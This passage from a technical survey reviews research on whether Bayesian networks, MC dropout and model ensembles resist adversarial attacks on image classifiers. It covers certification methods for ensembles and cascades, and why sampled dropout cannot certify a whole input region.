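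In a related result, Carbone and co-workers (2020) showed that for Bayesian networks, in the limit of infinite training data, the gradients that many attacks rely on vanish on the data manifold. The result applies to gradient-based attacks, and a zero gradient at one input does not determine the network's behaviour at other inputs. The margin 1 − x², for example, has zero slope at x = 0 but becomes negative once x exceeds 1.

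Gal and Smith also tested a network close to their ideal, with weights drawn by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). This sampling method approaches the exact posterior, the distribution of the weights given the training data, but takes too much computation for large networks. The test used synthetic images of the digits 0, 1 and 4, and the attack aimed to change the label. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the attack succeeded on 14% of images against the HMC network, while random noise of the same size changed 10% of the labels. Against an ordinary network, the attack succeeded on 52% and noise on 3%. With changes of up to 0.2, the attack succeeded on 32% of images against the HMC network and 97% against the ordinary one.

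### Early detection with dropout

Feinman and co-workers (2017) built an early uncertainty-based detector with MC dropout. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, with a variance threshold of 0.02 across dropout passes, it rejected 96% of adversarial examples and only 1% of legitimate images. Carlini and Wagner (2017) then designed an adaptive attack that aimed for both a wrong prediction and low variance. It bypassed the detector 98% of the time, but only with unusually large changes to the images. Smith and Gal describe dropout as a partial exception in Carlini and Wagner's survey of defences, since all the other methods failed outright.

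According to Ledda and colleagues, the attack needed such large changes because the variance grows while the prediction is switching from the correct class to a wrong one, and falls again once the wrong class clearly dominates. The entropy of the ordinary network in Gal and Smith's experiment shows the same pattern. Under attack, it averaged 0.45 with changes of up to 0.1, but only 0.03 with changes of up to 0.2. A detector that does well against weak attacks can therefore fail against stronger ones, even if neither kind targets the uncertainty score.

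Smith and Gal found a more basic problem with MC dropout. They compressed MNIST images to points on a two-dimensional map, generated new images from points across the map, and measured the network's uncertainty on each. They found "holes" far from the training data, where the network confidently classified meaningless images. They attribute these holes to dropout covering only weights close to one good setting, while the posterior also includes very different settings. Gal and Smith found no holes with HMC.

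Combining several dropout networks closed some of the holes. For input changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST, it also lowered the success rate of a label-changing attack from 37% to 26%. This improvement is modest, and the attack did not target the ensemble's uncertainty.

Smith and Gal also tested detection on photographs of cats and dogs, using a ResNet with dropout in its final layers and 20 passes per image. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clean or noisy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Against one iterative attack that changed 90% of the labels, mutual information had an AUC of 0.73, while predictive entropy had only 0.07 because the attacked images almost always had lower entropy than the others. Smith and Gal concluded that mutual information was useful for detection,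 but acknowledged that attacks on dropout networks could still succeed without visibly changing the image.

Feng and colleagues later found errors in the code for this experiment, including faulty cropping of the noisy images and normalisation layers that leaked information between test images. These errors made the network accept noisy images and reject both clean and attacked ones, so detection looked better than it was. After the corrections, detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy.

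### Attacking Bayes

Feng and colleagues examined several other claims that Bayesian networks are naturally robust. Carbone and colleagues, and Bortolussi and colleagues in a follow-up, had reported high accuracy under attack for small Bayesian networks on MNIST. The table compares some of their figures with those from a corrected evaluation. Variational inference here means fitting a simple distribution to the posterior.

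| How the weights were obtained | Clean accuracy (re-evaluated) | Reported accuracy under a 40-step attack | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.9% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The original attacks had failed for numerical reasons. Very large scores inside the networks had reduced many gradients to zero, so the attacks had no direction to follow. The code also applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and a second application flattens them. With ten classes, it turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and each of the nine zeros into 0.085, so the attack gets a much weaker signal. Feng and colleagues accept the theorem about infinite data, but conclude that it does not explain the behaviour of these networks.

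They then ran their own tests on three image data sets with four kinds of Bayesian network: HMC, MC dropout and two forms of variational inference. The attacker knew the full model and could draw weights from it. The ℓ∞ radii were the usual 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The Bayesian networks were no more robust than ordinary ones. A 40-step attack on the prediction alone cut the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST from 99.3% to 0.6%, while an ordinary network of the same design fell to 1.1%. On CIFAR-10, MC dropout fell from 94.1% to 4.2%, and an ordinary network fell to 4.7%.

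This result for HMC differs sharply from Gal and Smith's, but the tests were not equivalent. Feng and colleagues used all ten digits and a larger radius, and they averaged over ten sets of weights at each step of the attack instead of using one.

A network that misclassifies nearly every attacked image could still be safe if it rejected those images. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network classifies all clean images correctly and all attacked images wrongly, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects every clean image first scores 12.5%. The table gives the averages for three attacks.

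| Data set and method | One-step attack on the prediction | 40-step attack on the prediction | Attack on prediction and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, MC dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, function-space variational inference | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST, MC dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
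| CIFAR-10, MC dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |

The uncertainty score seemed excellent at detecting the one-step attack, partly because that attack left some images correctly classified. Under the 40-step attack, most of the networks were less certain about clean images than about attacked ones, so abstention removed mainly correct answers. The last attack was also designed to lower uncertainty, and it usually reduced the score further, but for MC dropout on MNIST, attacking the prediction alone was already enough.

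HMC on MNIST is an exception, though Feng and colleagues describe every method as failing. It scored 60.2%, above the 50% expected from random rejection, so its uncertainty was still somewhat informative under attack. This fits Gal and Smith's view that better inference gives better uncertainty. But the network had only about 100,000 parameters, and on FashionMNIST HMC did worse than random rejection.

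### Raising and lowering uncertainty

An attacker may also target the uncertainty score without trying to change the prediction. Lowering the score can make a system accept an input it should reject, such as an image of something outside its classes. Raising it can make the system abstain on ordinary inputs and overload the people who review them. A certificate for a defence that may abstain, as defined in the first section, does not rule out this overload, because it lets the defence reject any altered input.

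Feng and colleagues tested the first kind with mixtures of MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing images. A digit classifier gets every clothing image wrong, so it should reject those first. Without an attack, all four methods averaged about 84% on the measure used above. When the attacker altered the clothing images to lower their uncertainty, the classifiers rejected mostly digits, and HMC dropped to 47% and the other methods to between 15% and 20%.

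Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attacked a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten units each, trained on MNIST by variational inference. They raised the network's entropy on MNIST digits and lowered it on images from notMNIST, a set of letters from A to J. Changes to the digits with an ℓ2 length of 0.5 raised the entropy so much that it was nearly useless for identifying unfamiliar images. Lowering the entropy on the letters was harder, but changes of the same size nearly removed the difference in entropy between the two sets. In a balanced mixture of the two, keeping only the images with the lowest entropy no longer gave high accuracy.

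These attacks need only samples from the model's predictions, so they do not depend on a particular method of Bayesian inference. Knowing the architecture may not matter much either. Arce and colleagues used a Bayesian neural network with three hidden units to predict wine quality, and attacks computed on a different architecture worked almost as well as those computed with full knowledge. But both networks are tiny, so the results are weak evidence of how large a change an attacker would need against a modern classifier.

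### When uncertainty rises under attack

Some recent studies still report that uncertainty reveals adversarial examples. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on simulated images of landmines, grenades, projectiles and rockets. They ran 100 dropout passes per image and used the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty score. One clean image had a variance of 0.222. An iterative attack caused a misclassification and raised the variance to 2.454 at a radius of 0.02 and 5.614 at 0.03. One-step attacks also changed the predicted class, with variances of 0.278, 0.434 and 0.555 as the radius grew from 0.001 to 0.05.

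All these attacks were designed only to change the prediction, so they do not test the defence against an attacker who also tries to keep the variance low. Even so, the reported variances would make it hard to choose a threshold. One noisy image that the network classified correctly had a variance of 0.839, higher than that of any of the three one-step attacks. A threshold low enough to reject those attacks would also have rejected this correct prediction.

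The size of the variances suggests another reason for caution. The variance of a single probability cannot exceed 0.25, and the sum over four classes cannot exceed 0.75, so the values of 2.454 and 5.614 must come from scores not yet converted into probabilities. The variance of such scores can grow even when every dropout pass gives the same class the highest score. If one pass puts a class ahead by 20 and another by 30, the variance of the lead is 25, yet both passes give that class a probability of almost 1.

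Lekhak and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn that the variance may not rise under every kind of attack. Feng and colleagues' results for MC dropout confirm this, since attacks on the prediction alone often made the network more certain.

### Does adversarial training protect the uncertainty score?

Feng and colleagues argue that adversarial training is the only approach whose empirical robustness has held up over time at the usual attack strengths. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, propose that adversarial training also protects the uncertainty score, without any special defence. They measure robustness by the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can produce by altering an input within the budget.

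Their theoretical argument concerns a two-class problem with unlimited data. Suppose that the true probability of a class at some input is z. Ordinary training leads the network to predict z, while adversarial training leads it to predict

z − β(2z − 1)

where β measures how far an attacker can shift the predicted probability. This moves the prediction towards one half. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, for example, the network predicts 0.82 instead of 0.9, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits.

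Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes it harder for an attacker to raise or lower the entropy of a model's predictions. The entropy starts higher in an adversarially trained model, so the attacker must reduce it by more to reach a given level. To raise it to the maximum, the attacker must make the classes tie, and adversarial training makes it harder to push an input that far. They tested 15 adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, all from the public benchmark RobustBench, and report that the results support the theory.

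The argument makes greater robustness plausible but doesn't bound the span. A higher starting entropy does not limit how fast an attacker can lower it. An attacker can also raise the entropy almost to its maximum without changing the prediction, since a probability of 0.51 gives 0.9997 bits. And if clean inputs have higher entropy, the designer has to raise the threshold τ to keep accepting them, which removes some of the protection against low-entropy attacks. The evidence also comes only from the entropy of single networks, so it doesn't establish whether adversarial training would protect the disagreement between dropout passes or between samples from a Bayesian network. Feng and colleagues found that earlier work on adversarial training for Bayesian networks had not tested systems that use uncertainty to reject inputs.

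### What an attack can establish

If the network gets even one altered input wrong and the system accepts that input, the claim of robustness is false, but only for that network, radius and threshold. Feng and colleagues showed that Bayesian inference alone does not make a network robust at the radii they tested. Their results do not rule out a robust Bayesian network.

A failed attack does not prove robustness and can be misleading, as the re-evaluation of HMC on MNIST shows. Feng and colleagues recommend several checks for errors in an attack, including increasing the radius until the attack succeeds. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so if a classifier still appears accurate at that radius, the attack is faulty. An attack that passes these checks gives stronger evidence of robustness when it fails, but it does not establish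 a uniform bound, which for a Bayesian network must also account for the distribution over its weights.

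## Can an ensemble of networks be certified?

Of the three uncertainty methods, the deep ensemble is the easiest to certify, because a trained ensemble is a fixed function. Five networks and a last layer that averages their scores form one larger network. Averaging is linear, so verifiers for ordinary networks can in principle compute sound bounds for the ensemble without modification, but the bounds may be too loose or take too long to compute.

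An ensemble's size matters most for complete verifiers, which may have to consider every combination of signs of the unstable ReLUs. A network with 50 unstable ReLUs has about 10^15 combinations, and an ensemble of five such networks has about 10^75. Linear relaxation needs only about five times as much computation for five members as for one.

The certificate also has to match the way the ensemble combines its members' outputs. Deep ensembles average class probabilities, but averaged raw scores are easier to certify, and the two can give different answers. Suppose three members have margins (the correct class's raw score minus the other's) of 3, −1 and −1 on a two-class problem. The average margin is 1/3, so the averaged scores give the correct class. The members' probabilities for the correct class are 0.95, 0.27 and 0.27, which average to just under 0.5, so the averaged probabilities give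 the wrong class. A certificate for averaged scores therefore does not cover an ensemble that averages probabilities. A verifier can include the softmax in its analysis, but it must then approximate another nonlinear function.

### Bounding the members together

An ensemble might have two members whose margins are 0.5 + x and 0.5 − x, for x between −1 and 1. Their average is 0.5 everywhere, so the ensemble is robust. But each margin falls to −0.5, the first at x = −1 and the second at x = 1. A verifier that averages the members' minimum margins gets −0.5 and cannot certify the ensemble. Both minima are exact, but they occur at different inputs, and an attacker can submit only one input at a time.

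Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, avoid this error by adding the members' linear bounds before minimising. Linear relaxation gives each member t a lower bound Λ_t · δ + d_t on its margin, where δ is the change to the input. If the members have weights a_t that add up to 1, the ensemble's margin over a ball of radius ε is at least

Σ_t a_t d_t − ε‖Σ_t a_t Λ_t‖\*

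The combined bound adds the slopes Λ_t before taking the norm, so opposite slopes cancel. In the example, the slopes are 1 and −1, and equal weights give the exact bound of 0.5. If the first member has weight w, the bound is 0.5 − |2w − 1|, which is positive for any w between 0.25 and 0.75. The combined bound is never worse than the average of the separate bounds, because the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms.

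Combined bounds can still be too loose. The two-input margin that linear relaxation failed to certify earlier, 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is also the average of two members' margins, 2.5 − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and 2.5 − 2ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Relaxing one ReLU at a time therefore fails here too, and the constraint that fixes this now has to link ReLUs in different members.

An averaged ensemble is not always more robust than its best member. If every member is correct throughout a ball, the average is too, so the ensemble's true radius is at least that of its least robust member. In the 0.5 ± x example, the ensemble's radius is larger than either member's radius of 0.5. But if one member has a constant margin of 1 and another has a margin of 1 − 3x, the average is 1 − 1.5x. The ensemble's radius is then 2/3, which is larger than the second member's 1/3 but smaller than the first member's, which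 is infinite.

### Unanimity, majority and averaging

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) studies three ways to combine an ensemble's members. Under unanimity, the system answers only if all members agree, and otherwise rejects the input. Under majority voting, it answers only if more than half of them agree. Under averaging, it always answers with the class that has the highest average score. Under the first two rules, an attack succeeds only if the system gives a wrong answer instead of rejecting the input.

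Certifying each member separately can be enough for the first two rules. If one member is certified for the correct class, the members cannot all agree on a wrong one, so the unanimity system is robust. A majority system is robust if more than half of its members are certified for the correct class. Both tests are sound but can miss robust ensembles. In the 0.5 ± x example, neither member is robust on the whole interval, yet they are never both wrong at the same input.

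Jonas and Evans proved that a certificate for an averaged ensemble also covers a unanimity ensemble with the same members. If the correct class has a higher average score than a rival class at an altered input, at least one member must score it higher than that rival, so the members cannot all choose the rival. This member can differ between inputs. In the example, the second member is correct at x = −1 and the first at x = 1. The averaged system answers correctly at both inputs, while the unanimity system rejects them.

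A correct average does not guarantee a correct majority vote. With margins of 3, −1 and −1, the average is correct but the majority is wrong. The average can also be wrong when the members never agree on a wrong answer. If two members have constant margins of 0.1 and −1, the first is always correct, but their average is always wrong.

Jonas and Evans tested these rules on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. They trained each member to resist attacks on only some of the digits, such as one digit per network in the ten-member ensemble. They certified the ensembles with the linear relaxation that Kolter and Wong had developed for single networks. The table shows their best ensemble of each size.

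| Members | Rule | Certified | Errors on clean images | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single network | 72.7% | 5.0% | None |
| 2 | Unanimity | 77.3% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | Averaging | 78.1% | 3.0% | None |
| 5 | Unanimity | 84.1% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| 5 | Averaging | 85.3% | 1.7% | None |
| 10 | Unanimity | 85.4% | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| 10 | Averaging | 85.6% | 1.5% | None |

Most of the improvement seems to come from specialisation, not from cancellation between members. The specialist for the digit 3 was certified on 84.2% of images of that digit, but on only 8.5% of all images. Ten such specialists together cover about 85% of the test set, even when each is certified separately. Combined bounds added at most 1.2 points. Specialising by the attacker's target worked much worse. When one member resisted changes into even digits and the other resisted changes into odd digits, only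 35.6% of images could be certified.

Majority voting failed because each network in the five-member ensemble specialised in two digits, which is also why unanimity did well. Three members were hardly ever certified on the same image, so almost no image passed the test. This result reflects how the networks were trained and the fact that each was certified separately, and does not show that majority votes are easy to attack.

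Jonas and Evans also tried an exact mixed-integer solver on the average of two very small networks. The solver certified more of the 100 test images for the average than for either member at every ℓ1 distance tested. But it did not always finish within 240 seconds, and adding convolutional layers made it much slower, so they used linear relaxation for the larger ensembles.

### Choosing the weights

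RobBoost, the method of Zhang and colleagues, chooses the weights a_t to make the combined bounds as large as possible on the training data. It first rescales the members' scores, because a network whose scores are ten times larger would otherwise dominate the average without being any more robust. It then adjusts one weight at a time. Members that do not help can get a weight of zero, which makes the ensemble smaller.

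The researchers trained 12 networks for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, with different architectures, and compared RobBoost with weighting the networks equally. Certified accuracy here is 100% minus their reported verified error.

| Data set and ℓ∞ radius | Certified, equal weights | Certified, RobBoost | Clean accuracy, equal weights | Clean accuracy, RobBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.4% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
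| MNIST, 0.3 | 61.4% | 63.4% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 48.3% | 50.5% | 61.7% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.5% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 39.1% |

The gains are modest, and single networks have since done much better. AD-CERT certifies 65.1% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 with one network. Zhang and colleagues also tested an ensemble of five MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained on a random 80% of the pixels. With equal weights, the ensemble certified 56.1% of the images at 0.3, compared with 57.0% for its best member alone and 57.2% when RobBoost optimised the weights. So averaging can lower certified accuracy, and optimising the weights may do little more than restore it.

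Before choosing the weights, RobBoost discards every training example on which all members have a negative bound, which probably limits what it can gain. The rationale is that no ensemble could certify such an example. The 0.5 ± x example disproves this, since both members' bounds are −0.5 but the combined bound is 0.5. The final certificates are still valid because the bound holds for any weights, but the weights are chosen without the examples where cancellation matters most.

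Zhang and colleagues also trained members one at a time, each to improve the combined bound of the earlier ones. This raised certified accuracy from 60.2% with one network to 65.4% on MNIST at 0.3, and from 48.8% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Most of the improvement came from the first two or three members.

### Why a cascade of certified networks can fail

A cascade tries its members in a fixed order and returns the answer of the first one that certifies its own prediction at the given input. If none does, it returns the last member's answer without a certificate. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the cascade's certificate can be false even if every member's certifier is sound. Cascades had seemed to raise certified accuracy because only one member has to certify each image.

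Two members with a single input and a radius of ε = 1 are enough to show the problem. Each member predicts class A below a threshold and class B above it. The threshold is −0.2 for member 1 and 1.5 for member 2.

- At x = 0, member 1 predicts B but is only 0.2 from its boundary, so it cannot certify. Member 2 predicts A and is 1.5 from its boundary, so the cascade returns A with a certificate.
- At x' = 0.9, member 1 is 1.1 from its boundary and can certify B. The cascade returns B and never consults member 2.

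The two inputs are only 0.9 apart, so the certificate at x = 0 is false. Member 2's certificate is valid, but it guarantees only that member 2 will keep predicting A, not that the cascade will keep using member 2.

An attacker can narrow the search for such failures. If a member certifies B at x', it must predict B throughout the ball around x', which includes x. So only members that already predict a different class at x can give a wrong certified answer at x'. The other way to fool the cascade is to stop every member from certifying, so that the last member answers, and to make that member wrong. Mangal and colleagues' attack, CasA, tries both.

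By the same reasoning, a cascade is safe at x if all its members predict the correct class there and it abstains when no member can certify an answer. Any member that certifies an answer at x' must give the same answer as at x, so the attacker can force an abstention but not an error. If the cascade falls back on its last member instead of abstaining, that member must also be certified at x.

Mangal and colleagues attacked other researchers' published cascades of two to seven networks. The table compares the cascades' claimed certified accuracy with their accuracy under attack for six of the 15 configurations.

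| Data set | Norm and radius | Certified, best member | Claimed by the cascade | Cascade under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 7.7% |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 1.58 | 44.0% | 74.5% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 51.7% | 58.7% | 56.7% |

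The attack found false certificates in every configuration, for between 2.7% and 88.9% of the images the cascade certified. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade under attack is almost always less accurate than the certified accuracy of its best member. Their results show this in only seven of the 15 configurations, all on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the cascades stayed above that level, but this does not prove they are more robust, since a stronger attack might succeed more often. To save time, the attack used approximations of the members' certifiers. For one MNIST cascade, attacking the real certifiers instead lowered accuracy from 7.7% to 4.9%.

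A cascade of verifiers avoids this problem if they all examine the same network, as the linear and semidefinite verifiers described earlier do, because each proof then concerns the same function. The same is true when Cullen and colleagues take the largest of several smoothing radii for one model. Taking the largest radius needs almost no extra computation and does not add to the failure probability, because all the formulas use the same vote estimates.

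### Voting with certificates

Mangal and colleagues also give a sound rule for combining certified members without looking inside them. The ensemble predicts the class with the most votes. It certifies that class only if the certified votes for it outnumber all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. This is sound because certified members cannot change their votes within the ball, and at worst all the uncertified members could switch to the same rival.

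With five equal votes, three certified votes for A and two uncertified votes are enough to pass the test, since 3 is greater than 2. If A instead has two certified and two uncertified votes, and B has one certified vote, A leads by four votes to one but fails the test, because its two certified votes don't outnumber the two uncertified votes plus B's one.

A voting ensemble can certify more images than any of its members if their certificates overlap in the right way. Mangal and colleagues imagine three members that each certify 50 of 100 images, with exactly two members certifying each of the first 75. The ensemble then certifies those 75 images. An ensemble whose members certify entirely different images would certify none.

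Real ensembles did not achieve this balance. In the published cascades, later members had trained only on images that earlier ones could not certify, so the members' certificates rarely covered the same images. With equal votes, one MNIST ensemble certified 0.01% of the images, while its best member certified 95.5%. Learned weights usually gave more than 99% of the vote to a single member, which reduced the ensemble to that network.

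Mangal and colleagues then trained three networks on the full data with different random seeds, much as in a deep ensemble. These networks had the opposite problem, because they largely certified the same images. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, equal voting certified 43.5% and the best member 46.4%. Voting never certified more than the best member in their experiments.

### Choosing a member at random

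A randomized ensemble picks one member at random for each input and returns its output. This takes no more computation than running one network, and the attacker cannot know in advance which member will be picked. But it loses the benefit of averaging. In the 0.5 ± x example, the averaged ensemble is correct everywhere, but picking either member with equal probability gives the wrong answer half the time at x = 1.

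Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the usual attack on these ensembles makes them look more robust than they are. The attack follows the gradient of the members' average loss, which can lead to an input that fools none of them. For example, two members might have margins of 0.9 − x₁ and 0.9 − x₂, and the attacker might start at (0, 0) with an ℓ2 budget of 1. The average loss is highest at about (0.71, 0.71), where both members are still correct, with margins of 0.19. At (1, 0) the average loss is lower but the first member is wrong, so a better search for the highest average loss would not fix the attack.

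Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the members in turn and pushes the input towards each one's nearest decision boundary. It keeps a step only if the expected accuracy does not rise. For two-class linear members that all classify the original input correctly, they proved that ARC finds a successful change whenever one exists. For deep networks, ARC relies on a linear approximation near the current input and has no such guarantee.

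In each pair of networks tested, the first was adversarially trained and the second was trained on attacks against the first. With ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the pair had an accuracy of 61.1% under the usual attack but 40.7% under ARC. The first network alone had 45.7% under a standard attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, the pair had 35.9% under the usual attack and 19.5% under ARC, and the first network alone had 24.3%. Restarting the usual attack from ten random points did not make it stronger. In tests with different selection probabilities, accuracy under ARC was always highest when the first network was used alone.

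These results come from attacks, so they give upper limits on robustness. A lower limit is also possible, because the system chooses at random from a few fixed networks with known probabilities. If the members certified for the correct class have a total selection probability of q, the system answers correctly with probability at least q at every input in the ball. To guarantee a correct answer every time, all the members need certificates.

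### Smoothing an averaged ensemble

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, including an ensemble. Each noisy copy of the input goes through all the members, their combined answer counts as one vote, and the usual formula gives an ℓ2 radius.

Averaging can increase this radius because it reduces the effect of the noise on the margin. Suppose that under noise with σ = 0.5 each member's margin is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. One network then wins 84% of the votes, which gives a radius of 0.5. If any two members' margins have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the standard deviation to 0.77. The vote rises to 90% and the radius to 0.65. Even an unlimited number of members would only bring the radius to 0.71, because averaging cannot remove errors that the members share. If all members respond to the noise in the same way, the radius does not grow.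 Five members also need five times as many forward passes, and the method may already take 100,000 per input.

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines smoothing with several techniques intended to make the ensemble's members differ. It trains five networks to imitate teachers' softened class probabilities on noisy images, and one version uses a different noise level for each network. It then combines their predictions using either a weighted average, which favours networks with higher certified accuracy, or a geometric median, which limits the influence of outliers.

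CEAR proves the standard smoothing guarantee for ℓ2 changes, including its failure probability α, with an ensemble as the base classifier. The proof does not cover the unsmoothed ensemble or its individual members. It also does not show that training with different noise levels or using a geometric median enlarges the radius. The evidence for those choices is experimental.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best noise level for each radius. SWEEN is an earlier smoothed ensemble with weighted members.

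| ℓ2 radius | One smoothed network | SWEEN | Best CEAR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 46% | 51% |
| 1.0 | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| 2.0 | 1% | 4% | 8% |

At radii of 0.5 and 1.0, at least half of CEAR's lead over a single network comes from using an ensemble, since SWEEN, also an ensemble, has that much of a lead too. The table also gives CEAR an advantage by showing the best of several versions at each radius. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues had already certified 65.5% at a radius of 0.5 with a smoothed system that used a diffusion model and extra training data.

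Some entries in the paper's tables also look wrong. On TinyImageNet, the certified accuracy of the single network rises from 7% at a radius of 0.4 to 9% at 0.5, which is impossible at a fixed noise level. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, one version of CEAR certifies 5% at a radius of 2.0. At that noise level, a radius of 2.0 requires the same share of votes as a radius of 1.0 with σ = 0.25, where every method certifies 0%, even on the much easier MNIST.

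CEAR's results for ℓ∞ attacks are purely empirical. Sadig and colleagues attacked one member at a time and measured how often the altered images fooled the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR and 60% against SWEEN. Their 97% figure for a single network is not comparable, because that attack targeted the same network it had to fool. They did not test an attack on all five members together, which someone who knows the whole ensemble could carry out.

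The certificates guarantee much less at that radius. An ℓ∞ change of 0.03 to a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.66. With σ = 1, CEAR's weighted version certifies 15% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 and 10% at 1.75. It therefore certifies between 10% and 15% of images against all changes of up to 1.66.

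## Why does Monte Carlo dropout not come with a certificate?

MC dropout also averages the predictions of several networks, but it draws new networks for every prediction. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how each of the T passes uses a different random mask to turn off some of the hidden units. At a dropout rate of one half, each unit is off with probability one half, and the network doubles the values of the remaining units so that each unit's average over the random masks stays the same.

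### Three averages over masks

A network with n droppable units has 2ⁿ possible masks, and therefore up to 2ⁿ subnetworks. A certificate for MC dropout could refer to any of three averages:

- The exact average includes every subnetwork, weighted by the probability of its mask. It is a fixed function of the input, but 50 droppable units already give about 10^15 subnetworks.
- The fresh-mask average uses T new random masks for each prediction. MC dropout normally computes this one.
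- The fixed-mask average uses the same T masks for every input. It is a finite ensemble, and verifiers can treat it like any other.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe Masksembles, a method that uses a fixed set of overlapping masks and falls between MC dropout and a deep ensemble. A certificate for such a system applies only to those masks.

Many users switch dropout off after training, which leaves a single ordinary network. A certificate for that network covers none of the three averages. For example, suppose there are two classes and the margin at some input is 0.3 − ReLU(z − 1), where z is the value of a hidden unit. With dropout off, z is 1 and the margin is 0.3, so the prediction is correct. With dropout on, z is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the margin is 0.3 or −0.7 and the correct class has a probability of 0.57 or 0.33. The exact average of these probabilities is 0.45, so it gives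 the wrong class.

### The sampling gap and the neighbour gap

The sampling gap is the difference between the average of T passes at an input and the exact average at the same input. Hoeffding's inequality limits this gap for any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a class probability. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the sample size needed for an error of at most θ, with a failure probability of at most γ:

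T > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

At 95% confidence, 100 passes estimate the probability of a class to within 0.136. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 738 passes, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 18,445. With enough passes, the user can make this sampling error as small as they want. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) develops estimators for the mean and variance of the output, but both still describe the output at a fixed input.

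The neighbour gap is the difference between the exact averages at two nearby inputs. It remains even with infinitely many passes. A version of the earlier two-ReLU example shows why:

m(x) = 1.5 − s · [z₁ReLU(x) + z₂ReLU(−x)]

Here z₁ and z₂ are independent masks, each equal to 0 or 2 with equal probability, and s sets how steeply the margin falls. At x = 0 both ReLUs are zero, so every mask gives a margin of 1.5 and the variance is zero, whatever the value of s. The exact average margin is 1.5 − s|x|, which stays positive for all x between −1 and 1 when s = 1, but becomes negative once |x| exceeds 0.015 when s = 100. Passes at x = 0 cannot distinguish these two networks, however many are run, and both networks get the lowest possible uncertainty score there.

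Cardelli and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier Bayesian analyses of adversarial examples, which estimate uncertainty at one input at a time. Their method verifies each sampled network on a whole region of inputs, and they tested it on dropout networks, among others.

### What it would cost to cover the whole ball

One way to close the neighbour gap would be to sample at many inputs throughout the ball. Dividing the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into three equal parts splits an ℓ∞ ball into 3^3072 boxes. The user could run the same T masks at the centre of every box and divide the permitted failure probability by the number of boxes. The required number of masks is then

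T > [ln(2/γ) + 3,072 · ln 3] / (2θ²)

For an error of ±0.05 at 95% confidence, this gives about 676,000 masks. The number of masks grows only with the logarithm of the number of boxes, so even boxes a hundredth as wide as the ball would need only about 2.8 million masks.

The main obstacle is therefore determining the sampled average at every centre, rather than drawing enough masks. With 676,000 shared masks, the sampled average is probably close to the exact average at every centre, but the user still has to determine the sampled average at all 3^3072 of them. A verifier could avoid checking the centres one by one by treating the masks as an ensemble of 676,000 networks, but even linear relaxation would then need about 676,000 times as much computation as for one network.

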